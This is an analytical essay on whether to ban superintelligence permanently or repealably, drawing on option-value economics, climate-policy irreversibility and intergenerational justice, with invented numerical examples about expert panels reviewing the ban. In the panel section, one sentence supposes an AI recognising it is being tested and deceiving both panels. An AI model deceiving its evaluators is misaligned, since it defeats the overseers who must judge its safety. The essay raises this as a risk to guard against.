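An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year. If McAleese is right in guessing that alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk a year, a year of delay would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. If research were only a tenth as productive, the gain and the loss would almost cancel. McAleese says his estimate is very uncertain, so the comparison favours a ban of some decades only if safety work makes reasonable progress. It doesn't support a delay of hundreds of years, because the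 yearly risk from waiting would continue while the gains from alignment research ran out.

AI itself could also change the background hazard. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI might help more people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. A ban that began after such systems had spread would prolong this danger without the protection a successful superintelligence might offer. An earlier ban with a low enough limit on capability might avoid much of this danger.

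### How the option to build safely can deteriorate

The argument for a repealable ban holds only if later officials will have at least as good a choice as officials have now. An overhang could leave them with a worse one. Bostrom worried about the sudden jump in capability when a ban ends. McAleese adds that cheap hardware increases the number of organisations that could build superintelligence. A small team may have no money for safety research and may escape inspectors' notice. More competitors also make it harder for everyone to agree to go slowly.

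Suppose building superintelligence would cost $100 billion when a ban begins, and the cost halves every two years. After 20 years, it would be about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. After 40 years, it would be about $95,000, and no government could monitor everyone with that much money. If restrictions on hardware and research slowed the halving to once every five years, the cost after 40 years would still be about $390 million. These figures are invented, but they show that how long a ban stays useful depends heavily on whether it also slows the fall in cost. Such restrictions would also deny cheaper computing to people with harmless uses for it.

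If people learn little during the ban, even a small drop in the chance of success can make waiting worse than building now. In the earlier example, building now had an 80% chance of success and was worth 20 units, while waiting with a 10% chance of decisive learning was worth 23.4. Building now would be better if the overhang reduced the chance of success after the ban to just below 79%. But if a perfect test were certain to arrive, waiting would be better as long as the later chance of success was above about 22%, because the official would build only if the test came out well.

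Expertise could decline while hardware improves. A forty-year ban would outlast the careers of most of today's AI researchers. Papers and code would survive, but the next generation would have no practical experience of training and correcting very large models. This lack of experience might help enforce the ban, since fewer people could break it, but it would also leave fewer people able to build superintelligence carefully once the ban ended. Research on existing models could preserve some of these skills, which is another reason to protect that research by law.

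A ban could also change who builds superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret, and that a national security exemption might shift AI from civilian companies to the armed forces. Later officials would then have to decide whether to trust a different and perhaps less careful group of developers. He also worries that a ban might never end.

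A ban can also make later bans harder to impose. Bostrom expects that if governments impose a pause too early and the public decides it was pointless, people will be less willing to accept another when it would be useful. A government that lifts a ban and then sees new signs of danger might therefore be unable to impose a second one.

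## Whether a permanent ban is irreversible too

The losses from a ban keep growing until someone lifts it. Critics therefore reply that a permanent ban would be as final as the disaster its supporters fear, so the asymmetry disappears.

### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

The usual definitions of an existential catastrophe support this reply because they cover a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In 2013, Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could have achieved. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide from the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his description of one version, in which "progress flattens out at a level perhaps somewhat higher than the present level".

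In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One of his examples is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may still ruin the rest of the child's life.

A ban on superintelligence is narrower than giving up all technological progress. It would meet Ord's definition of existential catastrophe only if most of humanity's potential depended on superintelligence, because he requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". His definition does include cases where there is still a remote chance of recovery, so a critic would only have to show that repeal is very unlikely, not impossible, to meet the requirement of permanence.

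Whether a ban counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on whether the term refers to how things actually turn out or to what people could expect beforehand, a question Greaves (2023) raises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Suppose a ban lowers humanity's chance of a flourishing future from 50% to 5% because later governments will almost certainly keep it. Most of the expected loss occurs on the day the ban passes, but if the term refers to actual outcomes, the ban isn't yet a catastrophe, because a later government might still lift it.

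### The longtermist case against never building

Longtermists believe that future people matter morally, that there could be an astronomical number of them, and that people today can affect how the future goes. They can use these beliefs to argue against a permanent ban.

1. Most of the value the future could hold depends on achievements such as settling other star systems, mastering biology and protecting civilisation from natural disasters.
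2. Humanity has almost no chance of these achievements without advanced AI.
3. Without it, people might live much as they do now for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them.
4. Such a future would contain only a tiny fraction of the possible value, say 0.0000001%, so it would be almost as bad as extinction.

The argument allows that AI might kill everyone. Its point is that people who try to avoid one existential catastrophe could cause another.

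These achievements probably do not require superintelligence. Much of the work might need only AI that can plan and act on its own, which takes far less capability. AI agents can already do some of this, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models.

People who make this argument also tend to confuse slow progress with no progress. If AI made research 100 times faster, people without it would need 10,000 years to do what they could do with it in a century. They would still have 90,000 years left before the asteroid. They might not even need AI to stop it, since NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

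Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that people can get "nearly all of the benefits we really want from AI" without going significantly beyond the frontier systems of that year. This is a judgment about what people want, and Aguirre may not have counted settling other star systems among those benefits. Some achievements might also be beyond human ability, however long people worked on them. Nobody can rule this out, so it is best to assign a probability to the claim that some achievements require superintelligence.

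Call that probability n, and let p be the probability that building superintelligence now would succeed. Assume that humanity would otherwise survive long enough to achieve whatever it can without superintelligence. For someone who cares only about fulfilling humanity's potential, a permanent ban is then better than building now if

1 − n > p.

If n is 70%, the ban is better only when building has less than a 30% chance of success, but if n is 10%, that threshold rises to 90%.

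### Whether stagnation is almost as bad as extinction

The comparison with extinction is correct if the value of the future is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. But this way of counting justifies extreme risks. Suppose stagnation achieves 0.0000001% of the possible value and a successful superintelligence achieves 50%. Building now is then better than a permanent ban whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.0000002%, so a government would have to accept a risk of killing everyone of up to 99.9999998%.

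A stagnant future could also contain many lives. If eight billion people were alive at any time and each lived 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live over the next 100,000 years. Extinction would prevent all of those lives. That loss is negligible in the longtermist argument only because it is compared with the loss of a billion times as many possible lives.

*Democratising Risk* criticises this approach for relying heavily on a combination of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism that it considers too unrepresentative of people's moral views. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* argues that preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, but that how much priority to give to preventing stagnation is a further question.

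People who reject total utilitarianism might still think stagnation is very bad. People living under a permanent ban would keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, which is a loss even to someone who doesn't care how many people ever exist. But 10 trillion lives like those of today would be much better than none, unless most such lives aren't worth living.

### What would make a ban permanent

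A bad outcome is irreversible only if people cannot get out of it. After extinction, nobody is left to change course, but people living under a ban can break, amend or abandon it. Legislators can call a ban permanent, but that doesn't stop legislators a century later from repealing it.

For a ban to last 100,000 years, thousands of successive generations would have to keep it. Suppose a new generation comes to power every 25 years, and each has a 1% chance of abandoning the ban. The chance that all 4,000 generations keep it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 quadrillion. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, each generation's chance of abandoning it would have to be about one in 5,800.

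This calculation assumes that each generation is as likely as the last to lift the ban. A ban could instead become harder to lift as researchers lost the skills to build superintelligence and people came to see the idea as unthinkable. If the first generation had a 10% chance of lifting the ban, and the chance halved with each later generation, there would be about an 81% chance that nobody ever lifted it, even though every generation would have the legal right to do so.

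A ban would be as irreversible as extinction only if somebody created an enforcer that could maintain it forever. The enforcer would have to find secret projects anywhere in the world and defeat any coalition that wanted to lift the ban, even one that included most of humanity. It would also have to keep the same aim as its staff and leaders changed.

Human institutions have never made a ban irreversible. An institution run by AI might, through the kind of lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, but their argument assumes AI that can do essentially all the relevant work as well as people can. A ban strict enough to stop such AI would therefore also block the most plausible tool for making the ban permanent. An agreement that let an international body keep a very capable AI for enforcement would be more likely to become irreversible.

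A ban run by people could still last much longer than it should. Bostrom worries that officials might introduce a short moratorium and keep it until it becomes permanent in practice. He thinks the risk depends on the kind of restriction.

- If the leading developer pauses voluntarily, the pause is likely to end when a competitor catches up.
- A government moratorium can last longer. It is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the very idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.
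- A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk, because there would be no country left where development could continue. The enforcement system might also lead towards global totalitarianism.

Advocates of an international ban face a trade-off. Without strong enforcement, development may move to the least cooperative countries, but strong enforcement will also make a mistaken ban harder to reverse.

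### An option that nobody uses

Losing an option is different from having one but never using it. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. A ban that people could lift at any time but never do would be an example of the latter, at least if lifting it would have been wise. The outcome could be exactly the same as if an unbeatable enforcer had kept the ban in place, but without the enforcer, any generation could have corrected the mistake.

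Bostrom describes how people might postpone superintelligence indefinitely without ever deciding to give it up. He compares them to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Ordinary discounting cannot easily explain the delay, since the swimmer would have to discount the future by around 50% per minute. Officials could similarly decide "not today" each time a launch date arrived, while sincerely expecting to go ahead later.

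Even perfectly consistent officials could produce the same result. The people who influence the decision might always be healthy and not very old, so waiting a few decades would suit them. Decades later, their successors would be in the same position and have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this endless postponement, but he worries about it more if one developer dominates or an international body has broad control over timing.

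A repealable ban is therefore worth little if later officials are too reluctant to lift it. The earlier example assumed an 80% chance of success and a perfect test on the way. In that case, the ban is better than building now only if officials would build after a good result more than about 28% of the time. If they would never build, a repealable ban is worth no more than a permanent one.

An option can also go unused for good reasons. Every generation might review the evidence, correctly conclude that superintelligence was still too dangerous, and keep the ban. The option to lift it would still have been useful, because it would have let each generation make that judgment.

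Ord describes a "desired dystopia", a terrible future that most people living in it want, such as a world that never recognises some serious injustice. A ban could persist in the same way if people were so used to early death that they no longer saw it as a reason to reconsider. They would be free to lift the ban but might not look for the evidence that would persuade them to.

### Irreversibility on both sides in climate economics

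In the wilderness problem that Arrow and Fisher studied, only development is irreversible. Climate policy is a closer precedent because, as Sunstein noted, it involves irreversible losses on both sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and firms cannot recover what they spend on cutting emissions.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the conflict between these two effects. People who expect to learn more about the harm may want to emit less now, to avoid environmental damage they cannot reverse. Or they may want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

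Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes a policy's "sunk costs", the spending that can't be recovered, from its "sunk benefits", the lasting damage it prevents. A cost-benefit analysis is biased towards acting now if it leaves out the sunk costs, and against acting now if it leaves out the sunk benefits. Pindyck reports Kolstad's 1992 finding that faster learning justifies lower emissions today if the policy has no sunk costs. If some of the costs are sunk, learning could justify either higher or lower emissions.

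Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for delay can be. A government can pay a one-off cost to cut emissions to zero for ever. The harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, so the government has to decide how bad the harm must get before it acts. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should act once the expected benefits of the cut equal the cost. In Pindyck's model, the harm has to reach γ/(γ − 1) times that level. If the harm has no tendency to rise or fall, γ is the positive solution to

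½σ²γ(γ − 1) = r,

where σ is how much the harm typically varies in a year and r is the discount rate.

If r is 4% and σ is 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the threshold for acting under ordinary analysis. If σ is only 10%, the multiple is about 1.4. The multiple doesn't depend on how long the pollution lasts, but that threshold is lower for longer-lasting pollution, so the government should still act sooner against it than against short-lived pollution.

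The policy in this model resembles a permanent ban because nobody can reverse it or recover its cost. Uncertainty is then a reason to delay the ban until the danger is clearer. Advocates of a ban draw the opposite conclusion from the wilderness problem, but this model shows that they cannot assume option value favors a ban. In the model, however, pollution builds up gradually and the government can always act later. Officials who wait for clearer evidence about superintelligence might lose the chance to ban it, because companies might build a lethal one first.

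Pindyck also mentions that Kolstad, in other work, found temporary emission cuts to be better than permanent ones. A government that can reverse its policy doesn't have to be as sure before adopting it. This is good evidence for making a ban repealable, though it doesn't show that a repealable ban is better than no ban.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) considers how much to emit when people cannot recover money spent on pollution control and some of the pollution never goes away. Pindyck describes an earlier version of the work, in which a catastrophe could strike at any time and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero, and more pollution made this more likely. According to Pindyck, this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect and simply works like a higher discount rate.

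The catastrophe is irreversible, but people in such a model have nothing to learn by waiting, because they know how likely it is and get no warning that would let them change their plans.

The same reasoning applies to the costs of a repealable ban. By the time a later government lifted it, companies might have abandoned half-built data centres and dispersed their research teams. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of decisive learning, building now would be better than a ban if these unrecoverable costs exceeded 3.4 units. If a perfect test were certain to arrive, building now would be better only if they exceeded 52 units. Both policies have irreversible effects, so the choice between them depends on how large those effects are and how much people will learn.

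### What permanence costs

A permanent ban gives up the option to build superintelligence later, so it loses the value of that option. In the example, never building is worth 0, so the loss is 23.4 units if there is a 10% chance of decisive learning, and 72 if a perfect test is coming.

The loss can be much smaller for people who think success is unlikely. If the chance of success is 10%, the option to wait for a perfect test is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 units. If the chance is 1%, the option is worth 0.9 units.

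A less reliable test may be useless to a pessimist. In the example, building is justified only if the chance of success is above 75%. Someone who starts at 10% would need a good result from a test that is right more than 96.4% of the time, and someone who starts at 1% would need one that is right more than 99.6% of the time. A pessimist who is sure nobody will ever have such strong evidence loses nothing by making the ban permanent.

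These figures depend heavily on how good a success would be. A longtermist might value it at billions of units instead of 100, so a permanent ban could give up a great deal even if the chance of success were only 1%. A permanent ban loses nothing, whatever the stakes, only if no possible future evidence would justify building. That might be true because superintelligence can never be safe enough, or because it would be undesirable even if it were safe. Someone who merely distrusts later officials has to accept that permanence loses something, and argue that preventing them from lifting the ban wrongly matters more than keeping the option to build.

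### Who wants superintelligence never built

Few prominent advocates of a ban want it to be permanent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but he reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. This fits their book's companion site, which rejects a permanent ban.

Aguirre comes closer when he writes that people should not build superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He calls for an indefinite hard limit on training computation and notes that humanity has chosen not to develop other technologies, such as human cloning. But he would allow people to develop superhuman systems once they judge them sufficiently safe, preferably with proof, as he later does in *Keep the Future Human*. His argument therefore depends on keeping the option that a permanent ban would remove.

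The forum writer H.F. described a future in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than about 10,000 years. In this future, either nobody ever develops artificial general intelligence, or governments ban or restrict it for humanity's safety. But in January 2024 H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic, and had also begun to question whether even a long pause was feasible.

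In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt makes an argument that could support never building superintelligence. Hunt relies on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to argue that nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of a superintelligence. People cannot fully understand or predict even today's AI, and they will understand more capable systems less well. Any safety measure would therefore work only with some probability, and Hunt expects a superintelligence to exploit even the smallest weakness.

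Hunt put this argument to Jan Leike, who was leading safety work at OpenAI at the time. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that the question is whether a solution is good enough. Leike is right that uncertainty alone doesn't rule out building, since the official in the example would accept almost a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than never build. Hunt needs the stronger claim that the chance of success will always be too low.

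Hunt does think the chance of controllable AI is extremely low. Yampolskiy told him that safety research might raise it from 1% to 2%, but Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. If the chance is one in a trillion, a perfect test would be worth less than a billionth of a unit in the example, so a permanent ban would give up almost nothing.

Hunt nevertheless asks only for a global pause in developing the most advanced AI, so that people can debate its safety. If he is right that the problem has no solution, people cannot find one by debating, and he should want the pause to be permanent. He has a reason to let people lift the ban if he thinks the debate might change their minds about building such AI.

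## Which options each policy leaves to later generations

There is also a moral argument for a ban, which is that people today should not settle the question of superintelligence for later generations. People today can change the world inherited by later generations, who cannot affect them in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* contrasts this one-sided power with power among contemporaries, which can shift over time. For example, a harmful policy on natural resources may leave later people with too few options unless they have the technology to adapt.

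### What one generation owes the next

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss proposed in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) that each generation should conserve options, quality and access for the next. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) summarises the options principle as a duty to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so as not to "unduly restrict" what later generations can do.

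Brown Weiss writes in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations* that each generation holds the planet in trust, so it may use the planet for its own benefit but must also look after it for those who follow. To work out what is fair, she follows the philosopher John Rawls and imagines people choosing rules without knowing which generation they belong to. They would want each generation to leave the planet no worse off, on balance, than it found it.

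Brown Weiss also thinks nobody should have to predict what later people will value. A permanent ban depends on such a prediction, because it assumes no later generation will have good reason to want superintelligence. Building a superintelligence that nobody can remove assumes every later generation will be willing to live with it, while a repealable ban requires neither assumption.

Her principle doesn't require people to preserve everything as it is, though, or to maximise diversity. She is mainly concerned with resources such as fresh water, and the ability to build a particular machine may not be that kind of resource. She also believes that no generation should have to make great sacrifices for later ones. A critic of a ban could cite this, since hundreds of millions of people would die during a ten-year ban, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

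It is also unclear how future people can have a right to inherit options, since they don't exist yet. Brown Weiss gives the right to generations instead of individuals, so nobody has to know how many people will be born or who they will be. This works only if another generation follows. If a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later generation whose right could be violated, so an advocate who relies on this right must also claim that human extinction would be bad.

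In a 1997 essay, the philosopher Brian Barry concluded that later people should have the opportunity to live good lives as they themselves conceive them. He didn't think it was enough for them to get what they want, because their surroundings will shape their wants. Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* quotes Barry's example of people who live happily among plastic trees and electronic birds. Barry thought "something horrible" would have happened to them if they didn't miss the real ones.

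If Barry is right, neither policy is justified just because the people who grow up under it are content. People raised alongside a superintelligence might love the world it had made, and people raised under a permanent ban might be content to die at 80, but in both cases their ancestors could still have left them too little.

Brian Barry held that later people should have the chance to be as well off as people are today, according to *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a lecture outline of his essay. They should not fall below that level except through their own choices, because they aren't responsible for the world they inherit. Barry distinguished this duty from generosity, which would mean leaving them much better off. By that standard, a permanent ban on superintelligence might be acceptable if later people still live as well as we do. A critic who thinks we owe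 later generations a superintelligence needs a more demanding view than Barry's.

### Counting options

Saying that one policy leaves more options than another requires a rule for comparing sets of options. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), by the economists Pattanaik and Xu, looks for a rule that meets three conditions.

1. Any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
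2. Adding a second option to a single one increases freedom.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one, doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that counting the options is the only consistent rule that meets all three. With four options, a, b, c and d, the sets {a} and {c} give equal freedom, so adding b to each shows that {a, b} and {b, c} do too. The sets {b} and {d} also give equal freedom, so adding c to each shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} give equal freedom, whatever the options are. The same reasoning extends to larger sets.

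According to *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), Pattanaik and Xu themselves found this rule too naive. The rule ignores what the options are. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it treats a choice between bad, terrible and disastrously terrible options as equal to a choice between good, excellent and incomparably excellent ones. Zwarthoed adds that choosing whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower would count as much as choosing a career.

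Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the condition that all single options give equal freedom. Under that condition, people who can only live under a permanent ban on superintelligence are no freer than people who can only launch a system that will kill them. Even when Foster weakens the conditions about adding options, the only rules left count options up to some limit and ignore the rest.

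The main rival view is that a set of options is worth only as much as its best option. The ability to build a lethal superintelligence then adds nothing, because people who could stay alive instead would have no reason to use it. But on this view, no option except the best adds any value. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. If only the best option matters, she loses nothing when every other career is closed to her.

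The political theorist Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden took a position between these two. They count an option only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else available, as Barberà and colleagues explain. Pattanaik and Xu later worked out a similar rule, which counts the options that a reasonable person might think best.

An option counts only if using it could be reasonable. If building superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a permanent ban would take nothing from later generations. If building it had an 80% chance of success, reasonable people would disagree about whether to try, so the option would count. Later generations may also have better evidence than we do, so the option counts if building could ever be reasonable for them, even if it isn't for us.

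An option that nobody should use can even do harm. Zwarthoed recounts the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a woman who shares a small island with a dangerous animal that wants to eat her. She has many choices, but all of them are about staying alive. A generation in which thousands of companies could build a lethal superintelligence might be in a similar position. A permanent ban would free people from that position only if it removed the means of building superintelligence, since otherwise they would still have to watch for anyone who broke the law.

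### Four histories, a century later

Suppose that in 100 years people will either welcome superintelligence or be wary of it, and nobody today knows which. The following figures are invented. People who welcome it value life with a successful superintelligence at 100 units and life without one at 40, while people who are wary value these at 20 and 60. If people lift a ban and build superintelligence, they have an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of extinction, which is worth 0.

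The table shows what people could choose under each history and what their best choice would be worth. It has two rows for a successful superintelligence, because people may or may not be able to switch it off.

| History | What people can choose | Number of options | Best option if they welcome superintelligence | Best option if they are wary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built, and everyone dies | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
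| Built successfully, with an off switch | Keep it or switch it off | 2 | 100 | 60 |
| Built successfully, with no way back | Live with it | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Banned permanently | Live without it | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Banned with power to repeal | Keep the ban or build | 2 | 80 | 60 |

By number of options, the repealable ban equals a success with an off switch, and the permanent ban equals a success with no way back. Foster describes a more informative rule, called effective freedom. One set of options gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference people might turn out to have. By this rule, a success with an off switch comes first, then the repealable ban, then the permanent ban. A success with no way back cannot be ranked against either ban, because it is better for people who welcome superintelligence and worse for people who are wary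 of it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow resolved such cases by averaging over the possible preferences. If both preferences are equally likely, a success with an off switch is worth 80 units, a repealable ban 70, an irreversible success 60 and a permanent ban 50.

But officials today can't guarantee success. If building now also has an 80% chance of success, it leaves people in 100 years with an average of 64 units with an off switch and 48 without one, both less than the 70 units from a repealable ban. The ban does better here even though nobody has learned anything about safety, because it lets wary people avoid the gamble. If later people were certain to welcome superintelligence, building now with the same chance of success would be worth 80 units, the same as the repealable ban.

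The result would change if an overhang reduced the later chance of building safely to below 68%. Building now with an off switch would then leave people in 100 years better off than the repealable ban would. The comparison leaves out everyone who lives and dies during that century.

### When one generation uses the option

A generation that lifts the ban and builds superintelligence takes the decision away from every later generation. If each generation had to leave that decision to the next, nobody could ever build, and a repealable ban would amount to a permanent one.

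The option to build superintelligence resembles a scarce good. Barberà and colleagues describe work by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy on options that only a limited number of people can have at once, so that giving one person an option may mean withholding it from another. With superintelligence, the people with competing claims live at different times. Suppose a new generation takes power every 25 years, and each has a 10% chance of building it. The chance that nobody has built it after 100 years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Otherwise, people would inherit a superintelligence or die out, even though the original policy was a ban that could be repealed.

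The example also shows how strict a duty to conserve options could be. Suppose the chance of success, s, is the same for every generation and at least 40%. Building with an off switch then leaves the next generation 80s units on average, while keeping the ban leaves it 30 + 50s, which is more unless success is certain. A generation that had to leave its successors options at least as good as those it inherited could therefore never take the risk of building.

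Brown Weiss's principle is less strict, because she wants each generation to be able to use resources without great sacrifice. A generation with many sick and dying people could give their interests some weight when deciding whether to build superintelligence, though it would still owe something to its successors. Barry worried about a generation that goes on a "gigantic spree" and leaves the next one impoverished. Launching superintelligence at a high risk of extinction would be an extreme case of this.

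The objection is even stronger against a permanent ban, which takes the option to build superintelligence from every later generation without anyone ever using it. When a generation builds superintelligence successfully, at least somebody benefits from the option.

People could also lose the option without a permanent ban, if the skills needed to build superintelligence disappeared. Barberà and colleagues note that a racist law that keeps someone out of professional football might seem to take away more freedom than a physical handicap that does the same. Steven Wall's *Autonomy and Options* argues that this difference matters less to the value of a person's options than people usually think. If he is right, people who may lawfully build superintelligence but have forgotten how are not much better off than people under a permanent ban. Brown Weiss counts research as part of what one generation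 owes another, so a generation that kept a ban might owe its successors the safety research they would need to end it well.

### The power to choose and the life people can lead

People who inherit only the power to build superintelligence may have fewer real opportunities than people who inherit a successful one. Sen calls such opportunities "capabilities", meaning the real freedom to do and be things that one has reason to value. Governments would hold the power to repeal a ban, and a woman living under it might have one vote among billions on whether to lift it. If she lived with a successful superintelligence, she might have more opportunities of her own, such as choosing among several careers over centuries of healthy life.

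This objection is a good reason not to judge a policy only by the political choices it leaves open. In the table, people who welcome superintelligence are better off with a successful one than with a repealable ban, even if they can never switch it off. But the objection compares a ban only with a successful superintelligence, and a government that allows building one also risks a disaster.

A successful superintelligence might not leave people free, either. Raz imagines a man who falls into a pit with enough food and water for the rest of his life, but only trivial choices to make. As Zwarthoed explains, Raz thinks an autonomous person needs some choices with long-term consequences, and enough variety to exercise the body, the imagination and the mind. If a superintelligence kept people healthy and entertained but they no longer decided anything important, they would be in much the same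 position as the man in the pit.

If a superintelligence gave people long lives and left them in charge of their own affairs, they would have far more opportunities than people under a ban. But if it gave them long lives and left them nothing important to decide, they might have no way to regain control. People under a repealable ban could still try for longer lives, though this would come too late for anyone who had already died.

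## How the reasoning changes when a ban can be repealed

If a ban can be repealed, later generations keep the option to build superintelligence, which a permanent ban would take from them. But a repealable ban doesn't guarantee protection, because officials who can lift it once superintelligence is safe can also lift it while superintelligence would still kill everyone.

Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of repeal every year. It survives n years with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 years and 13% for 100. If the chance never changes, somebody will eventually repeal the ban. If companies then build superintelligence, the ban will only have delayed it.

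The ban has a real prospect of lasting forever only if the yearly chance of repeal falls towards zero quickly enough. If the chance is 1 in 50 in the first year, 1 in 51 in the second, 1 in 52 in the third, and so on, the ban survives N years with probability 49/(49 + N). It then has a 33% chance of lasting a century and a less than 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, and repeal is still certain eventually. The yearly chance has to shrink faster than that, as it did in the earlier example where it halved with each generation.

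A delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety research halves that risk every 25 years. A ban with a constant 2% yearly chance of repeal would then cut the average risk at launch to about 8%. If research achieved nothing, the risk at launch would still be 20%, but people would have gained the years before it. An advocate who wants a few decades for research can therefore accept a 2% yearly chance of repeal, but not one who thinks superintelligence can never be safe.

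### Lifting a ban too early or too late

Officials who review a ban can make two mistakes. They can lift the ban while superintelligence is still too dangerous to build (wrongful repeal), or keep it after people could build superintelligence safely (wrongful retention).

Officials who wrongly keep a ban can lift it at the next review, but they cannot bring back people whom superintelligence might have saved in the meantime. If they wrongly lift the ban, they can reinstate it only until somebody builds a superintelligence that prevents people from making any later choice.

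In the earlier example, a success is worth 100 units, a catastrophe is worth −300, and one period's delay loses 10% of the value. Keeping the ban one period too long therefore loses 10 units, while lifting it when superintelligence is lethal loses 300.

Officials should therefore be more certain of success before lifting a ban if they expect better evidence by the next review. In the example, the chance of success they should require rises from 75% if they expect no more evidence to about 97% if a perfect test will be ready by then.

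After a mistaken repeal, officials have only as long to restore the ban as companies need to build superintelligence. If companies need two years, and officials have a 30% chance each year of noticing the mistake and restoring the ban, they would reverse about 51% of mistaken repeals in time. If companies had kept their data centres and staff ready and needed only six months, officials would reverse about 16%.

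### How small errors add up

Suppose superintelligence stays too dangerous for a century, and an expert panel reviews the ban every five years. At each review the panel has only a 3% chance of wrongly declaring superintelligence safe, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful repeal in 20 reviews is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

The ban's supporters have to win all 20 reviews, while its opponents have to win only one.

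A government could instead require two independent panels to agree. The chance that both are wrong at the same review is 0.03², or 0.09%, and the chance that this happens at least once in 20 reviews is about 2%. But the second panel makes it harder to lift the ban when superintelligence is safe. If each panel passes a safe system 80% of the time, both do so 64% of the time. A safe system would then need about 1.56 reviews on average instead of 1.25, which adds roughly a year and a half to the ban.

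In most cases that is a good trade. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be safe already or to stay dangerous for the whole century, and outcomes lose 10% of their value per decade of delay. On the example's scale, a ban with one panel is worth about 4 units over the 20 reviews, barely more than the 0 from a permanent ban. A ban with two panels is worth about 47. But a ban with one panel would be worth 35.5 if the panel met only once and the ban became permanent unless it approved, so a panel may be reliable enough for one review but not for twenty.

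Less frequent reviews also reduce the risk of wrongful repeal. If a single panel reviewed the ban every ten years, the probability of at least one wrongful repeal in a century would be 26%. But each wrongful decision to keep the ban would then last ten years.

### When the panels make the same mistake

Two panels protect people much less if they tend to be wrong together. Let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The chance that both wrongly pass a dangerous system at one review is

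0.03² + ρ × 0.03 × 0.97.

The table gives the result over 20 reviews, assuming that the panels' errors at one review have no connection with those at the next.

| Correlation between the panels | Chance of a wrongful repeal in 20 reviews | Chance that both pass a safe system at one review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 72% |
| 1 | 46% | 80% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the panels' errors makes a wrongful repeal about four times as likely. Their errors could easily be that correlated if the panels relied on the same tests or drew their members from the same few laboratories. An AI that recognised when it was being tested might also deceive both panels. To make their errors more independent, a government could have one panel study the system's inner workings and the other its behaviour.

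If a panel instead interpreted the evidence the same way at every review, the chance of a wrongful repeal over the whole century would fall to 3%, the same as at a single review. But there would also be a 20% chance that the panel rejected a safe system in all of its reviews, so later reviews could not be relied on to correct the mistake. Making a fresh judgment at each review increases the chance that a ban will eventually be lifted, whether it is mistaken or justified.

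An independent panel to certify that AI development may resume would be hardest to find under an international ban. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discusses this problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Within one country, a company can show its evidence to a neutral regulator, much as an aircraft maker does. An international panel might include people working for a rival government, who could pass on the company's methods. Carlsmith expects the leading country to be very reluctant to take that risk. If it withheld the methods, the panel would have to judge the system without some of the most important evidence.

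### The case for giving up the power to repeal

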